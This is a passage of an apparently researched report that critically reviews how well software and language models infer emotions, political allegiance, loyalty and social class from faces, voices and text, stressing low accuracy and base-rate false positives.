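The Association for Psychological Science also reports a reply by Jessica Tracy and other psychologists who defend basic emotions. They argue that expressions are informative even without a one-to-one match to six emotions, and they propose studying the face together with the voice, head and body, which might identify a smile of embarrassment, for instance. Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, co-wrote an earlier article accusing Barrett of undermining the science that shows people interpret expressions in universal ways. But Barrett and colleagues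 quote a passage in which Keltner also wrote that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial movements and every experience of an emotion.

More recent work gives the defenders some support. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This suggests that faces carry information that six categories miss. But a pattern across tens of thousands of videos can still be a weak guide to any one of them, and the two camps disagree less about this practical limit than their public dispute suggests.

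### From muscle movements to the name of an emotion

Most conventional face software relies on the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks expressions into 46 action units, each a visible movement such as raising the inner brows. The system only describes these movements and does not assign emotions to them.

The software finds the face, estimates which action units are active and how strongly, and compares the combination with the patterns its designers have linked to each emotion. For example, it classifies raised inner brows, lowered brows and downturned lip corners together as sadness. Version 8 of FaceReader, a widely used commercial program of this type, detected 20 of the 46 units and used them to choose among six emotions and a neutral state, according to *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection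 of emotion–behavior relationships* (Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova, 2026).

Aldenhoven, Nissen and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices*, tested a version with very simple mathematics. An iPhone's depth camera describes a face as 52 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each movement. The researchers rescaled these numbers for each person, so that someone with naturally low brows would not seem to frown all the time. They then averaged recordings of each of seven emotions to get a typical pattern, p, and compared each new face, v, with every pattern:

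cos(v, p) = v·p / (|v| |p|)

This value is 1 when the movements have the same proportions in both patterns, and lower when the proportions differ. The program chooses the emotion with the highest value. Because the formula ignores overall strength, the program labels faint movements as readily as strong ones. It always chooses one of the seven emotions, which do not include concentration, even if the person feels none of them.

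The program was right 68.3% of the time about which emotion participants had been told to show, against an average of 58.9% for three human raters. The comparison probably overstates the program's advantage, because staff demonstrated each expression before the participants copied it, and the typical patterns seem to have come from the same recordings that the program then classified.

The software can make errors both in detecting facial movements and in naming the emotion. Barrett and colleagues report that automated detection matched expert coders more than 90% of the time under ideal laboratory conditions. In a 2017 contest with everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%. A stricter score, which penalises both missed movements and false alarms, was below 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Newer systems probably detect movements better, but even perfect detection would not make a movement a more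 reliable sign of a feeling.

### Posed and spontaneous faces

FaceReader's best-known accuracy figure comes from posed pictures. *Overconfident, but angry at least* (Kasek, Sepsi and Lázár, 2025) reports that the program recognised 88% of the expressions in two standard sets, compared with 85% for human participants. Posed expressions tend to be exaggerated and to follow the textbook patterns the software looks for, so the figure is close to a best case.

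Spontaneous expressions are much harder to classify than posed ones. According to Kim, Bian and Krumhuber (2025), in *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases*, more than 75% of spontaneous expressions of the six basic emotions depart from the textbook pattern. Software typically classifies 50% to 70% of them correctly, and human observers 15% to 65%. Researchers have still mostly used posed faces. Kim and colleagues found that 84% of 43 recent articles in the journal *Emotion* that used faces showing the six emotions used posed ones.

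Average accuracy also hides which emotions a program gets wrong. Shepelenko and colleagues report that software tends to label weak expressions as neutral, and that it recognises happiness well and fear badly. In *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026) tested a commercial Japanese program on 40 healthy young adults who posed positive, neutral and negative faces. They measured agreement with kappa (κ), which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The program separated positive from neutral faces very well (κ = 0.83), but its separation of negative from neutral faces (κ = 0.15) was not statistically different from chance. Anyone using such a program to look for discontent would depend on its ability to separate negative from neutral faces, which was its weakest result.

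Beards, glasses and anything else that covers part of the face cause further errors. Shepelenko and colleagues showed pictures of dogs to 88 people, invited them to donate money, and put electrodes on the faces of about half of them. Both groups reported similar feelings and gave similar amounts, but FaceReader's measurements differed between them. Its sadness and anger scores were related to donations only in the group without electrodes. Subtracting each person's scores from just before the picture appeared brought the results closer to what people said they felt.

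The same experiment is evidence that spontaneous facial expressions carry useful information. People who showed more negative emotion tended to give more money, whether the measure was the software, the electrodes or self-report. A fundraiser could learn something about an audience from such scores, even if many individual readings were wrong.

### Culture, context and masking

People from different countries often agree about how to pose an emotion. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies that found moderate to strong evidence of shared poses for anger, fear and surprise across Canada, Gabon, China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. But a pose shows what someone believes an expression looks like, and people's spontaneous expressions matched the expected patterns much less well.

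There is less evidence from small, remote societies, and it gives weaker support to universality. The 2019 review found no study that had systematically measured spontaneous expressions in such a society. Other studies have examined how people there interpret faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw threat and anger in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western research treats as fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania.

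Context changes both the face people make and how others interpret it. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific faces. People who rated the photographs drew different conclusions when they could read the scenario. The actors were trying to convey an emotion, so ordinary people who aren't trying are unlikely to be easier to read.

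People can also produce an expression on purpose. The Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is reputed to be a sign of real happiness, but people can make one when they are not happy. They may also feel happy without making one. Barrett and colleagues describe a study of 55 winning judo fighters in which only eight smiled this way, all during a social interaction.

People can also hide their expressions from cameras. Shepelenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tried to suppress their emotions while electrodes and FaceReader measured their faces. The electrodes still picked up muscle activity, but FaceReader detected no change.

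### Voices

El-Tawil and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether a system trained on observers' labels can estimate what speakers feel. They trained speech and text models on labels from MSP-Podcast listeners, then tested them on two other sets of recordings that both observers and speakers had rated. The sets were natural monologues, which speakers rated straight afterwards, and acted conversations, which speakers rated later while watching themselves on video.

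The ratings covered activation, from calm to excited, and valence, from negative to positive. The table gives concordance correlations, which resemble r but also fall when estimates are too high, too low or too spread out. Each row gives the result for the trained model that agreed best with observers.

| Recordings and scale | Observers with speakers | Model with observers | Model with speakers |
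|---|---|---|---|
| Natural monologues, activation | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Natural monologues, valence | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Acted conversations, activation | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Acted conversations, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

In the natural monologues, the models matched the speakers' own ratings about as well as the human observers did. For activation, neither the model nor the observers agreed with the speakers at all, even though the model had predicted the observers' ratings fairly well. A developer who had only the observers' labels would have concluded that the model worked.

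Some of the mismatch comes from timing, because speakers gave one rating for a monologue of about two minutes, while observers rated segments of about 12 seconds. But averaging the observers' ratings over the whole monologue raised their agreement with the speakers on valence only to 0.35, and did not help with activation. Agreement was higher in the acted conversations, probably because speakers who watch themselves on video are partly judging their own display, as any other observer would.

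Estimates of valence were much better when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate the personal significance of each passage from 1 to 5. At the top level, the concordance between its estimates of valence and the speakers' ratings of their monologues reached 0.8. At the two lowest levels, the concordance was close to zero.

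This could help decide when to trust an estimate, but the result needs an independent check. The same model rated the significance and estimated the feeling, so it may have given its highest ratings to passages where the speaker's feelings were obvious from the words. The researchers checked a tenth of the significance ratings for obvious errors and recommend using expert ratings in future.

### Models that see and hear

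Multimodal language models accept images or sound as well as text, so they can use cues that a transcript leaves out. The benefit depends heavily on the recording. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-audio, Alibaba's Qwen model and a third model on acted sentences, dialogue from the television series *Friends*, and unscripted opinion videos. GPT-audio named the correct emotion for up to 91% of the acted sentences. On the dialogue and opinion videos, GPT-audio and Qwen were right 51% to 62% of the time, and the third model did much worse.

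Even the 91% depended more on the words than on the voices. Those sentences were deliberately worded to express a particular emotion, and GPT-audio identified the emotion in 81% to 85% of them from the transcript alone. With the *Friends* dialogue, adding the sound lowered its accuracy from 60% to 58% with one prompt and from 61% to 54% with another. The sound did correct some errors caused by misleading transcripts, so it must have introduced at least as many new ones.

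GPT-audio made more mistakes when a speaker's words and voice conflicted. Jing and Laban scored each clip for this conflict. In all three collections, an increase of one standard deviation in the score raised the odds of an error by 15% to 25% when the model had the audio. The effect is modest, and they established it statistically only for GPT-audio. But such conflict is common in sarcasm, where a listener most needs to hear the voice.

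Vision models now agree with human judges of facial emotion about as well as the judges agree with each other. Hallmen and colleagues gave the computer-generated portraits to eleven open models. On the five emotions that the experts agreed about most, the average agreement between two experts was a kappa of 0.468. When the models wrote out their ratings, their average agreement with an individual expert was 0.425. This rose to 0.553 when the researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion and used the probability that the model gave to "yes". With this method, every model agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did.

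A model can score higher than a second expert because each expert's judgments are partly idiosyncratic, while the model's may come closer to what experts have in common. The average of three experts, scored against a fourth, reached 0.563, and only one model scored higher. The new method's gain was also small and inconsistent on photographs of real people posing.

The prompt can affect results more than the choice of model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than chance with a prompt that demanded exactly 25 emotions for every face, and 0.432 with a prompt that did not. Older reports that such models can't read faces may therefore reflect bad prompts. Disagreement among the experts is harder to fix. Their agreement averaged only 0.20 across all 40 emotions, so for many of these labels models have little shared opinion to learn from.

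### Words

Even without a face or tone of voice, writers can state their emotions directly, as in "I'm furious". Such self-reports are often the best evidence of emotion in a text, but they can mislead because people write them with a reader in mind. A customer may exaggerate anger to get a refund, and an employee may write "happy to help" while annoyed.

Much commercial analysis of text measures sentiment, which is how positive or negative the words are. The simplest systems add up scores from a word list, with rules for phrases like "not really angry" and "terribly beautiful". Language models should handle such phrases better, but even a correct reading of the words can misjudge how the writer feels. For *Remembering past emotions* (2025), Nazareth, Truong and colleagues recorded 17 people aged 66 to 86, nearly all born in the Netherlands, as they talked about happy and sad memories. The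 speakers rated how they had felt at the time and how they felt now, and the sadness had faded considerably. A transcript about a painful divorce may be full of negative words even though the speaker has made peace with the divorce.

Sentiment also differs from attitude. Someone who writes "so glad they lost" is expressing pleasure, but also hostility to the losing side. A sentiment score for the whole sentence may be positive, which would mislead anyone who wants to know what the writer thinks of that side.

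Irony reverses the literal meaning, and the words alone may give no sign of it. "Great speech, Minister" could be praise or mockery. A model may be able to tell which if it also has the speech, the rest of the conversation or the writer's earlier posts. With only those three words, it can at best estimate how often people write them sincerely.

Models are also worse at inferring emotions that people don't show. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested models in Chinese and English, with separate questions on apparent and hidden emotion. Several models scored about 43% to 61% on apparent emotion and about 24% to 51% on hidden emotion, and each did worse on the hidden kind. In a test like this, someone has decided what the hidden emotion is and written enough clues to make the question answerable, but a person who is really hiding a feeling may leave no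 clues.

### When a frown becomes hostility

Suppose a man watches a political speech on his laptop while software analyses his face through the camera. He lowers his brows and presses his lips together. The software detects both movements correctly but reports anger, and a profile records him as hostile to the speaker. But he partly agrees with the speech and is straining to follow it.

The viewer did frown, but inferring anger from the frown was a guess. Inferring hostility from anger was another guess, because the camera can't show what a person is angry about. Even if the viewer was angry, it might have been about the problem the speaker was describing.

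Some invented but plausible numbers show how unreliable it can be to infer anger from a scowl. Suppose viewers are angry in 50 of every 1,000 moments and scowl in 30% of those, which gives 15 angry scowls. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 950 moments, because they are concentrating, puzzled or squinting, that adds about 48 more. Only 15 of the 63 scowls, or 24%, would then come from anger, and software that relied on scowls would miss 35 of the 50 angry moments. If people scowled in only 1% of the moments when they were not angry, the share of scowls that came from anger would rise to about 61%. The share therefore depends heavily on how often people scowl when they are not angry, which most studies have not reported.

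Kasek and colleagues' study is an example of this mistake. They recorded 35 Hungarian adults listening to literary readings, scored their faces with FaceReader, and combined the anger and disgust scores into a measure called hostility. People who had overestimated their performance on memory tests scored higher on this measure, and the researchers concluded that anger and hostility are typical of overconfident people. They defended the software as valid in at least 88% of cases, but that figure is for posed pictures. People also commonly frown when they listen closely, so the overconfident listeners may have been concentrating harder.

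A model that takes in the whole scene can avoid some of these errors. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, asked online annotators to describe the emotions they saw in videos of people making a wooden bird feeder with a robot's help. They compared those descriptions with the output of two Gemini models and of an older system that combined a face classifier with an object detector. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.860 for similarity in meaning to the annotators' descriptions, and the older system scored 0.771. Gemini described one serious-looking participant as showing "concentration and focus", the same words an annotator had used.

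Gemini's advantage over the face classifier came mainly from describing the scene freely. When it had to pick one emotion from happy, sad, angry, neutral, surprise, fear and disgust, it showed no statistically significant advantage. That list omits concentration, so a system limited to it cannot report that state.

Gemini's descriptions were not clearly more accurate in tone. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the older system was on average 0.43 more negative than the annotators, which is consistent with it misreading effort as annoyance. Gemini 2.5 Flash was on average 0.58 more positive. Hong and colleagues interpret this as better alignment because the annotators mostly saw neutral or pleasant moods, but Gemini's average gap from the annotators was larger than the older system's. A system that describes nearly everyone as content would rarely label anyone hostile, but it would also miss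 people who were upset.

The annotators were also only observers, so Gemini's score of 0.860 measures how closely it matched what they perceived, not how accurately it identified what the people building the bird feeder felt.

### What better models can and cannot fix

Better models can fix much of this. They can detect movements in poor light, choose from a longer list of states, and combine a frown with what the person is doing and saying. They can also allow for a person's resting face. This matters especially for older people, whose wrinkles and downturned mouths can look like negative emotion, as Nazareth and colleagues point out.

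Training on more labels from observers will mainly make models better at predicting how observers label emotions. To estimate what people feel, developers need more recordings in which people report their feelings at the time. These reports are also imperfect, because people may not notice or be able to name what they feel.

Some errors will remain however good the model becomes. If an angry man and a concentrating man produce identical video, any model that has only the video must give both the same answer. Information theory states the general rule, known as the data-processing inequality:

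I(F; E) ≤ I(F; S)

Here F is the feeling, S is the recorded signal, E is an estimate made from that signal alone, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Analysing a recording can bring out information already in it, but can't add any about what the person felt. A better model may have learned that most frowns at a desk come from concentration. It would then be right more often on average, but wrong about a man who frowns at his desk because he is quietly furious.

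Another signal can help if it carries the missing information. The electrodes in the suppression experiment picked up muscle activity that the camera-based software missed. But measurements from inside the body don't directly reveal emotion either. Barrett and colleagues report that blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and that hundreds of experiments have found no pattern of bodily changes that reliably identifies one emotion. The person's own answer to a question is often the most informative addition, but someone profiling them covertly can't ask for it.

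## Political allegiance and loyalty

Although asking people how they feel often works, their answers about loyalty are unreliable because disloyal people have the most reason to lie and honest people may not know what they would do under pressure. Governments and employers have therefore long looked for ways to judge loyalty without relying on what people say about their own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* defines loyalty as a practical disposition to maintain an attachment that someone values for its own sake, such as to a friend, group or state, where doing so may require sacrifice. Some philosophers regard loyalty as mainly a feeling, but the entry favours conduct as the test. A lawyer can serve a client loyally without feeling any warmth, and someone whose devotion disappears at the first inconvenience is hardly loyal.

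On this definition, a person can be loyal and still think poorly of the people in charge. As feudal monarchy weakened, subjects who despised a corrupt king said they were loyal to the institution of kingship, partly to avoid charges of treason. Loyalty is also separate from party preference, since a civil servant may vote against every government she serves and still carry out its lawful policies. Obedience may come from fear, and an official who refuses an illegal order may be acting out of loyalty to the state. Public praise is easy to give, especially where criticism is dangerous, so it is weak evidence of loyalty.

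### Why there is no ready ground truth

The legal scholar George Fletcher describes a loyal person as someone who would refuse to follow a rival if one appeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that loyalty doesn't require a rival, since a friend who gets up at 2 a.m. to collect you from a broken-down car is also being loyal. On either view, calling someone loyal means predicting how they would behave in a situation that may never arise.

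Even when people have a chance to leave a group, their choice is hard to interpret as evidence of loyalty. A soldier may stay at his post because deserters get shot. An employee may turn down a competitor's offer because she doesn't want to move house. People also sometimes leave because the group has betrayed them, which isn't obviously disloyal.

It is very hard to train or test a system for detecting disloyalty because there are few known traitors, and those who were caught may differ from those who weren't. The people labelled loyal also include any undiscovered traitors. If a developer had ten confirmed cases and the system flagged nine, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would still run from about 56% to almost 100%.

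Systems measure proxies for political allegiance and loyalty, such as what people say, what they join, whom they know, how they react to political material and whether they seem to be lying.

### Political views from text

Political orientation is the proxy with the best evidence, because people can at least say which party they support. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and a small open model could infer if the writers of online posts leaned Republican or Democratic. The posts came from 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had won approval in a conservative or a Democratic forum. For the Reddit users, the researchers tested the models only on comments made outside those two forums.

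They scored the models with F1, which rewards finding a party's supporters and penalises assigning other people to it. Random guessing would score 0.5 here. From a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. Combining the texts about which it was most confident gave better results for each user:

| Texts used | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Other topics | 0.69 | 0.80 |

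Avoiding political forums therefore gave Reddit users little protection. Religion was almost as revealing as politics on Debate.org, while sport, music and fashion revealed less. Some clues were words that one side used more, such as "Taylor Swift" among Democrats on Reddit. But both parties used "minimum wage" about equally, so the model must also have relied on what people said about it. The results held up when Lee and colleagues filtered out texts that still seemed political.

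GPT-4o's stated confidence also tracked its performance, unlike in some of the personality research. The model scored close to chance on the texts where it reported the least confidence and above 0.8 on those where it reported the most.

Newer models may well do better, but the study's sample limits the result more than the model does. Everyone in the study had either announced a party or won approval from a party's supporters, and the model chose between only two answers. The study did not test independents or people who hide their views, and anyone screening for disloyalty is mostly looking for the latter.

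In a country split evenly between two parties, a system that treated support for the opposition as disloyalty would flag half the population even if its inferences were perfectly accurate.

### Political views from faces

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used profile pictures of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating site who had described themselves as liberal or conservative. Standard face-recognition software converted each face into 2,048 numbers, and a regression model used them to predict the person's label. Given one liberal and one conservative face, the model correctly identified which was which in 72% of pairs, compared with about 55% for people. Its accuracy was 69% when both faces had the same age, gender and ethnicity.

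Accuracy is higher on pairs than on individuals. If the two groups are equal in size and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, 72% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 66% on individuals, and 69% to about 64%.

*Facial recognition technology and political orientation*, a critical blog post, points out that the study assumes everyone is a liberal or a conservative. More than half of the dating site's users had chosen something else, such as "centrist" or "don't know", and the study left them out, along with people who preferred not to state their politics. The post therefore treats 72% accuracy as an upper bound, whereas Kosinski argues that more pictures per person or a purpose-built model would beat it. Both could be right, because more pictures would help separate declared liberals from declared conservatives, but including everyone else would make the task harder.

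It is also unclear what the program had learned. Kosinski found that head position, expression, glasses and facial hair together gave only 59% accuracy, and he did not claim that liberals and conservatives are born with different faces. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, examined a similar model trained on about 3,300 Danish local election candidates. For men, it relied partly on their shirt collars. Cropping the collars out lowered its accuracy from 65% to 61%, the same as for women. The model was also more likely to label happier faces "right-wing".

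To rule out such cues, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, photographed 591 people at an American university. Participants wore black T-shirts, removed make-up and jewellery, shaved, tied back their hair and kept a neutral expression. After the researchers controlled for age, gender and ethnicity, the program's predictions correlated with self-reported orientation at 0.22. By the formula used earlier for personality, that would place about 57% of people in the correct half. The predictions of a model trained on these photographs correlated at 0.13 with the party of 3,401 politicians in three countries, equivalent to about 55% correct.

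The controls were good but incomplete. For example, ethnicity was recorded only as whether someone was judged to look white, although the results were similar among white participants alone. Faces and politics are probably weakly linked in this sample, and the results for politicians are some evidence that the link extends further.

The claim that people can do the same is less convincing. The abstract reports a correlation of 0.21 for human raters, but that is the highest of several results. The correlation was 0.02 with one rating per face, rose to 0.21 with eleven ratings for each of 145 faces, and fell to 0.02 with thirteen ratings for each of 59. Averaging eleven ratings can multiply a correlation by at most the square root of 11, about 3.3, which would raise 0.02 only to about 0.07, so most of the rise probably came from chance or from which faces happened to have that many ratings.

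Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, see this line of research as a revival of physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the body. They object that researchers treat a model's accuracy as support for a theory about why faces and character are linked, when many other causes, such as the collars, could produce the same accuracy. The objection leaves the laboratory correlation intact but counts against products that claim far more. Andrews and colleagues mention one tool, marketed to defence contractors, that supposedly detects both "terrorism" and "bingo playing".

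### Affiliations, contacts and reactions

Membership of a party, church or online forum is easier to verify than a person's opinions or reasons for joining. In a one-party state, many people join the party to advance their careers. Affiliations still provide some information about groups. GPT-4o was better at inferring Debate.org users' party from posts on topics that shared more users with political debates (r = 0.63 across topics). Lee and colleagues suggest that politically active people carry their habits of speech into other topics.

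A person's contacts can be evidence of their allegiance, since people tend to associate with others like themselves. But people also gain contacts through family and work. A system that counted foreign contacts would flag a diplomat, a journalist and an engineer with parents abroad, while a competent spy would hide such contacts. These errors would mostly affect immigrants and their children.

A system could also show people political material and record how they react. In July 2022 the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center, a state-backed research centre in eastern China, announced software that it said could use facial expressions and brain waves to judge how well Communist Party members were absorbing political education. Press reports described the software as a test of loyalty to the party. The centre said it had tried the software on 43 party members, and took the announcement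 down after criticism online.

Even if the software did everything the centre claimed, it would have measured attention and perhaps agreement during a lesson, rather than loyalty. Faces reveal feelings poorly, so it may not have measured agreement at all. A bored supporter could score worse than an opponent who listened carefully for something to object to.

### Lie detection

Someone who distrusts all these signals may instead ask people directly and check whether they are lying. Most research on automated lie detection from language uses written or transcribed statements. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of this research and combines the results of 3,653 models. Their average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. People trained to score statements by hand for features such as detail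 reach about 70%, and unaided judges often do no better than chance.

Newer methods have not performed much better. Smaller language models, which researchers usually fine-tuned for the task, did 3.5 percentage points better than simple statistical models. Large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted, did 1.2 points worse. The review covers work found up to March 2025, so it misses recent models.

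Models also did poorly in a later test. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested whether four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could tell honest statements from deceptive ones. The 700 statements included denials of cheating, opinions about friends, courtroom testimony and hotel reviews. The models were right 54.6% of the time, and 54.5% of the time when they could consult the main writings on one of seven theories of deception.

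The choice of theory did change how suspicious the models were. With truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest, they judged 88% of statements to be true. With the verifiability approach, which looks for details that someone could check, they judged only 32% to be true. An agency could therefore make such a system trusting or harsh by changing its reading material, without making it any better at identifying liars. (Levine devised truth-default theory, but did not build the systems or analyse the results.)

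The average accuracy of 74.4% is higher partly because most of the models in the review were trained and tested on the same kind of lie. Fewer than a quarter were tested on a separate dataset, where accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower on average. Some models trained on lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions.

Part of the success may come from cues unrelated to lying. In the most widely reused data, the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A model could do well by telling the two sources apart, much as the interview model described earlier may have learned to recognise firefighters. Only about one in eight reports used fully verifiable statements.

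None of this resembles a test of loyalty. Writers of fake reviews have little to lose, and researchers couldn't check the answer to a question such as "Would you ever betray your country?" Adding video doesn't remove the problem. Andrews and colleagues describe a system for remote job interviews that detected lies with high accuracy from face and head movements, eye movements and pulse, but its developers had tested it on only four people.

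### Ten disloyal people among 10,000

Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff, of whom 10 are disloyal, and a test that correctly classifies 90% of loyal people and 90% of disloyal people. The test flags 9 of the 10 disloyal people and 999 of the 9,990 loyal people. Of the 1,008 people it flags, about 0.9% are disloyal.

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

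Suppose one employee in 1,000 is disloyal, and a test flags 90% of disloyal employees and 10% of loyal ones. A flag raises the odds that an employee is disloyal ninefold, from 1:999 to 1:111, so a flagged employee is still almost certainly loyal. For half of the flagged employees to be disloyal, the test would have to clear about 99.9% of loyal employees while still flagging 90% of disloyal ones.

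The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) made a similar calculation for the polygraph, which infers lying from bodily signals such as heart rate. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that the test would pick out the liar in 90% of pairs of one liar and one truthful person. The 72% for profile pictures is the same kind of figure. On the council's statistical model, if the test's two error rates were equal, it would correctly classify about 82% of liars and about 82% of truthful people, which makes it weaker than the test above. The council thought that real polygraph screening was unlikely to do even that well.

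The table compares the examples. The last row assumes that the average text-based lie detector is right equally often about true and false statements.

| Test, for 10,000 staff with 10 disloyal | Disloyal people flagged | Loyal people flagged | Share of flagged who are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time in both directions | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
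| Polygraph set to avoid false positives | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |
| Text-based lie detector, 74.4% accurate | 7 | 2,557 | 0.3% |

The setting in the third row misses eight spies, even though it classifies more than 99.5% of staff correctly. Declaring everyone loyal without any test would be right 99.9% of the time, so overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure of a screening system.

The National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph can be useful in a criminal investigation. If half of the suspects are guilty, 83% to 98% of those who fail it are guilty, depending on how strict the examiner makes it. The council found that the base rate matters far more than the test's accuracy or strictness. In its example, the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. At that rate, a test that was right 90% of the time would flag about 10,000 loyal agents for each spy.

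A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. Applying another 90% test to the 1,008 flagged people would then leave about 8 disloyal people and 100 loyal ones. But someone who reacts nervously to one interview will probably react nervously to the next, and two language models reading the same messages will make many of the same mistakes. The council noted that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the bodily responses that examiners expect from liars, in which case repeated testing would keep flagging the same innocent people.

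Doctors sometimes screen for uncommon diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for those who screen positive. There was no such follow-up test for the polygraph, and there is none for a loyalty score. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. It added that if agencies used the polygraph anyway, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, not directly to action against the employee.

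### Performing loyalty

These calculations assume that people behave as they would if nobody were testing them. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. People weigh the discomfort of pretending against the penalties for speaking honestly, which shrink as more people speak out. A government can therefore look popular for years and then lose its apparent support within weeks, as happened in Eastern Europe in 1989.

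Public behaviour may reveal little about people's private political views. Suppose one citizen out of 100 will protest alone, a second will join if one person is already protesting, a third if two are, and so on. All 100 end up protesting. If the second citizen instead waits for two others, the protest stops at one person. The two populations have almost identical private views, but an observer would conclude that the first is in revolt and the second is content.

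When disloyal people feign loyalty, a loyalty detector's detection rate and false-positive rate move closer together. If 99% of loyal staff and 99% of disloyal staff praise the leader, praise carries no information about loyalty. Disloyal people may even praise more, because they have more to hide. Better language models can't recover a difference that has disappeared from the text. Covert monitoring avoids this problem only until people suspect they are being monitored, and a model trained on what they wrote before then may fail on what they write afterwards. Bodily measures have a similar weakness. The National Research Council warned that people can deliberately alter every signal the polygraph records.

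Recent reports from the United States describe searches for hostile opinions, which are easier to find than disloyalty. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, and to revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. A month later, Reuters reported that officials had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to search staff communications for language hostile to Musk or President Trump. The agency denied using AI to make personnel decisions with Musk's team.

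Both searches, as reported, would have trouble with quotation, irony and reporting. A student may post a Hamas statement to condemn it. An employee who mocks the president in a private message may be entirely loyal to the agency and its work, just as subjects who despised their king could still be loyal to the crown.

A search like this can change behaviour even if it identifies no one correctly or never takes place. Whether or not the Reuters story was accurate, staff who read it had reason to be careful about what they typed. The National Research Council made the same point about the polygraph, which deters people and prompts confessions because they believe it works. A government that mainly wants silence may have little reason to care about false positives, since punishing some innocent people at random also frightens the rest. For an agency that wants to catch spies, the same fear is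 harmful because it drives away good staff. Those who pass the test also gain trust they may not deserve.

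## Social position: class, rank and influence over others

Social position is better documented than loyalty, because payrolls, diplomas and staff directories record a good deal about it. The term can mean socioeconomic position, often called class, which is a person's income, education and occupation. It can also mean formal rank, which is their place in an organisation's chain of command, or influence, which is their effect on what other people think and do.

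A persuader uses class, rank and influence in different ways. Income and occupation give some idea of what a person can afford, what they worry about losing and which arguments relate to their daily life. Rank indicates who can approve a contract or open a confidential file, and the leaked files of GoLaxy, a Chinese company discussed later, include maps of organisations. Influence matters to a persuader who can reach only a few people directly and hopes they will win over the rest.

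A person's influence over others often doesn't match their class or rank. For example, a junior assistant who has spent twenty years in a ministry may be badly paid, have no degree and supervise nobody. Yet advisers ask her how to word a request to the minister, and new officials ask her whom they can trust. A persuader who relied on salaries and job titles would ignore her and might spend months on a deputy director whose colleagues copy him into emails but don't listen to him. But the assistant would be the wrong target for someone who needs a signature, because she can't sign anything.

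### Income, education and occupation from text

People seldom post their salaries, but a language model can combine hints they do post, such as mentions of rent, exam deadlines and shift work. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 520 Reddit profiles from 2012 to early 2016. The researchers read the comments and labelled eight attributes, noting how certain they were of each label. Nine models then guessed the attributes with no training on the task. GPT-4, the best model, matched the label with its first guess 85.5% of the time. It did worst on the attributes that make up class: 71.6% for occupation, 67.8% for education and 62.5% for income.

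The income figure is based on 40 people. For the other 480, the researchers either found no sign of income or weren't sure enough of their reading. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 76%, and it applies only to people whose comments revealed their income. The researchers also labelled income from their own reading, without payslips or answers from the users, so the model and the label could both be wrong in the same way. Some of the errors were near misses, though. For instance, GPT-4 tended to choose "low income" over "no income", and allowing it a second guess raised its accuracy on income to 87%.

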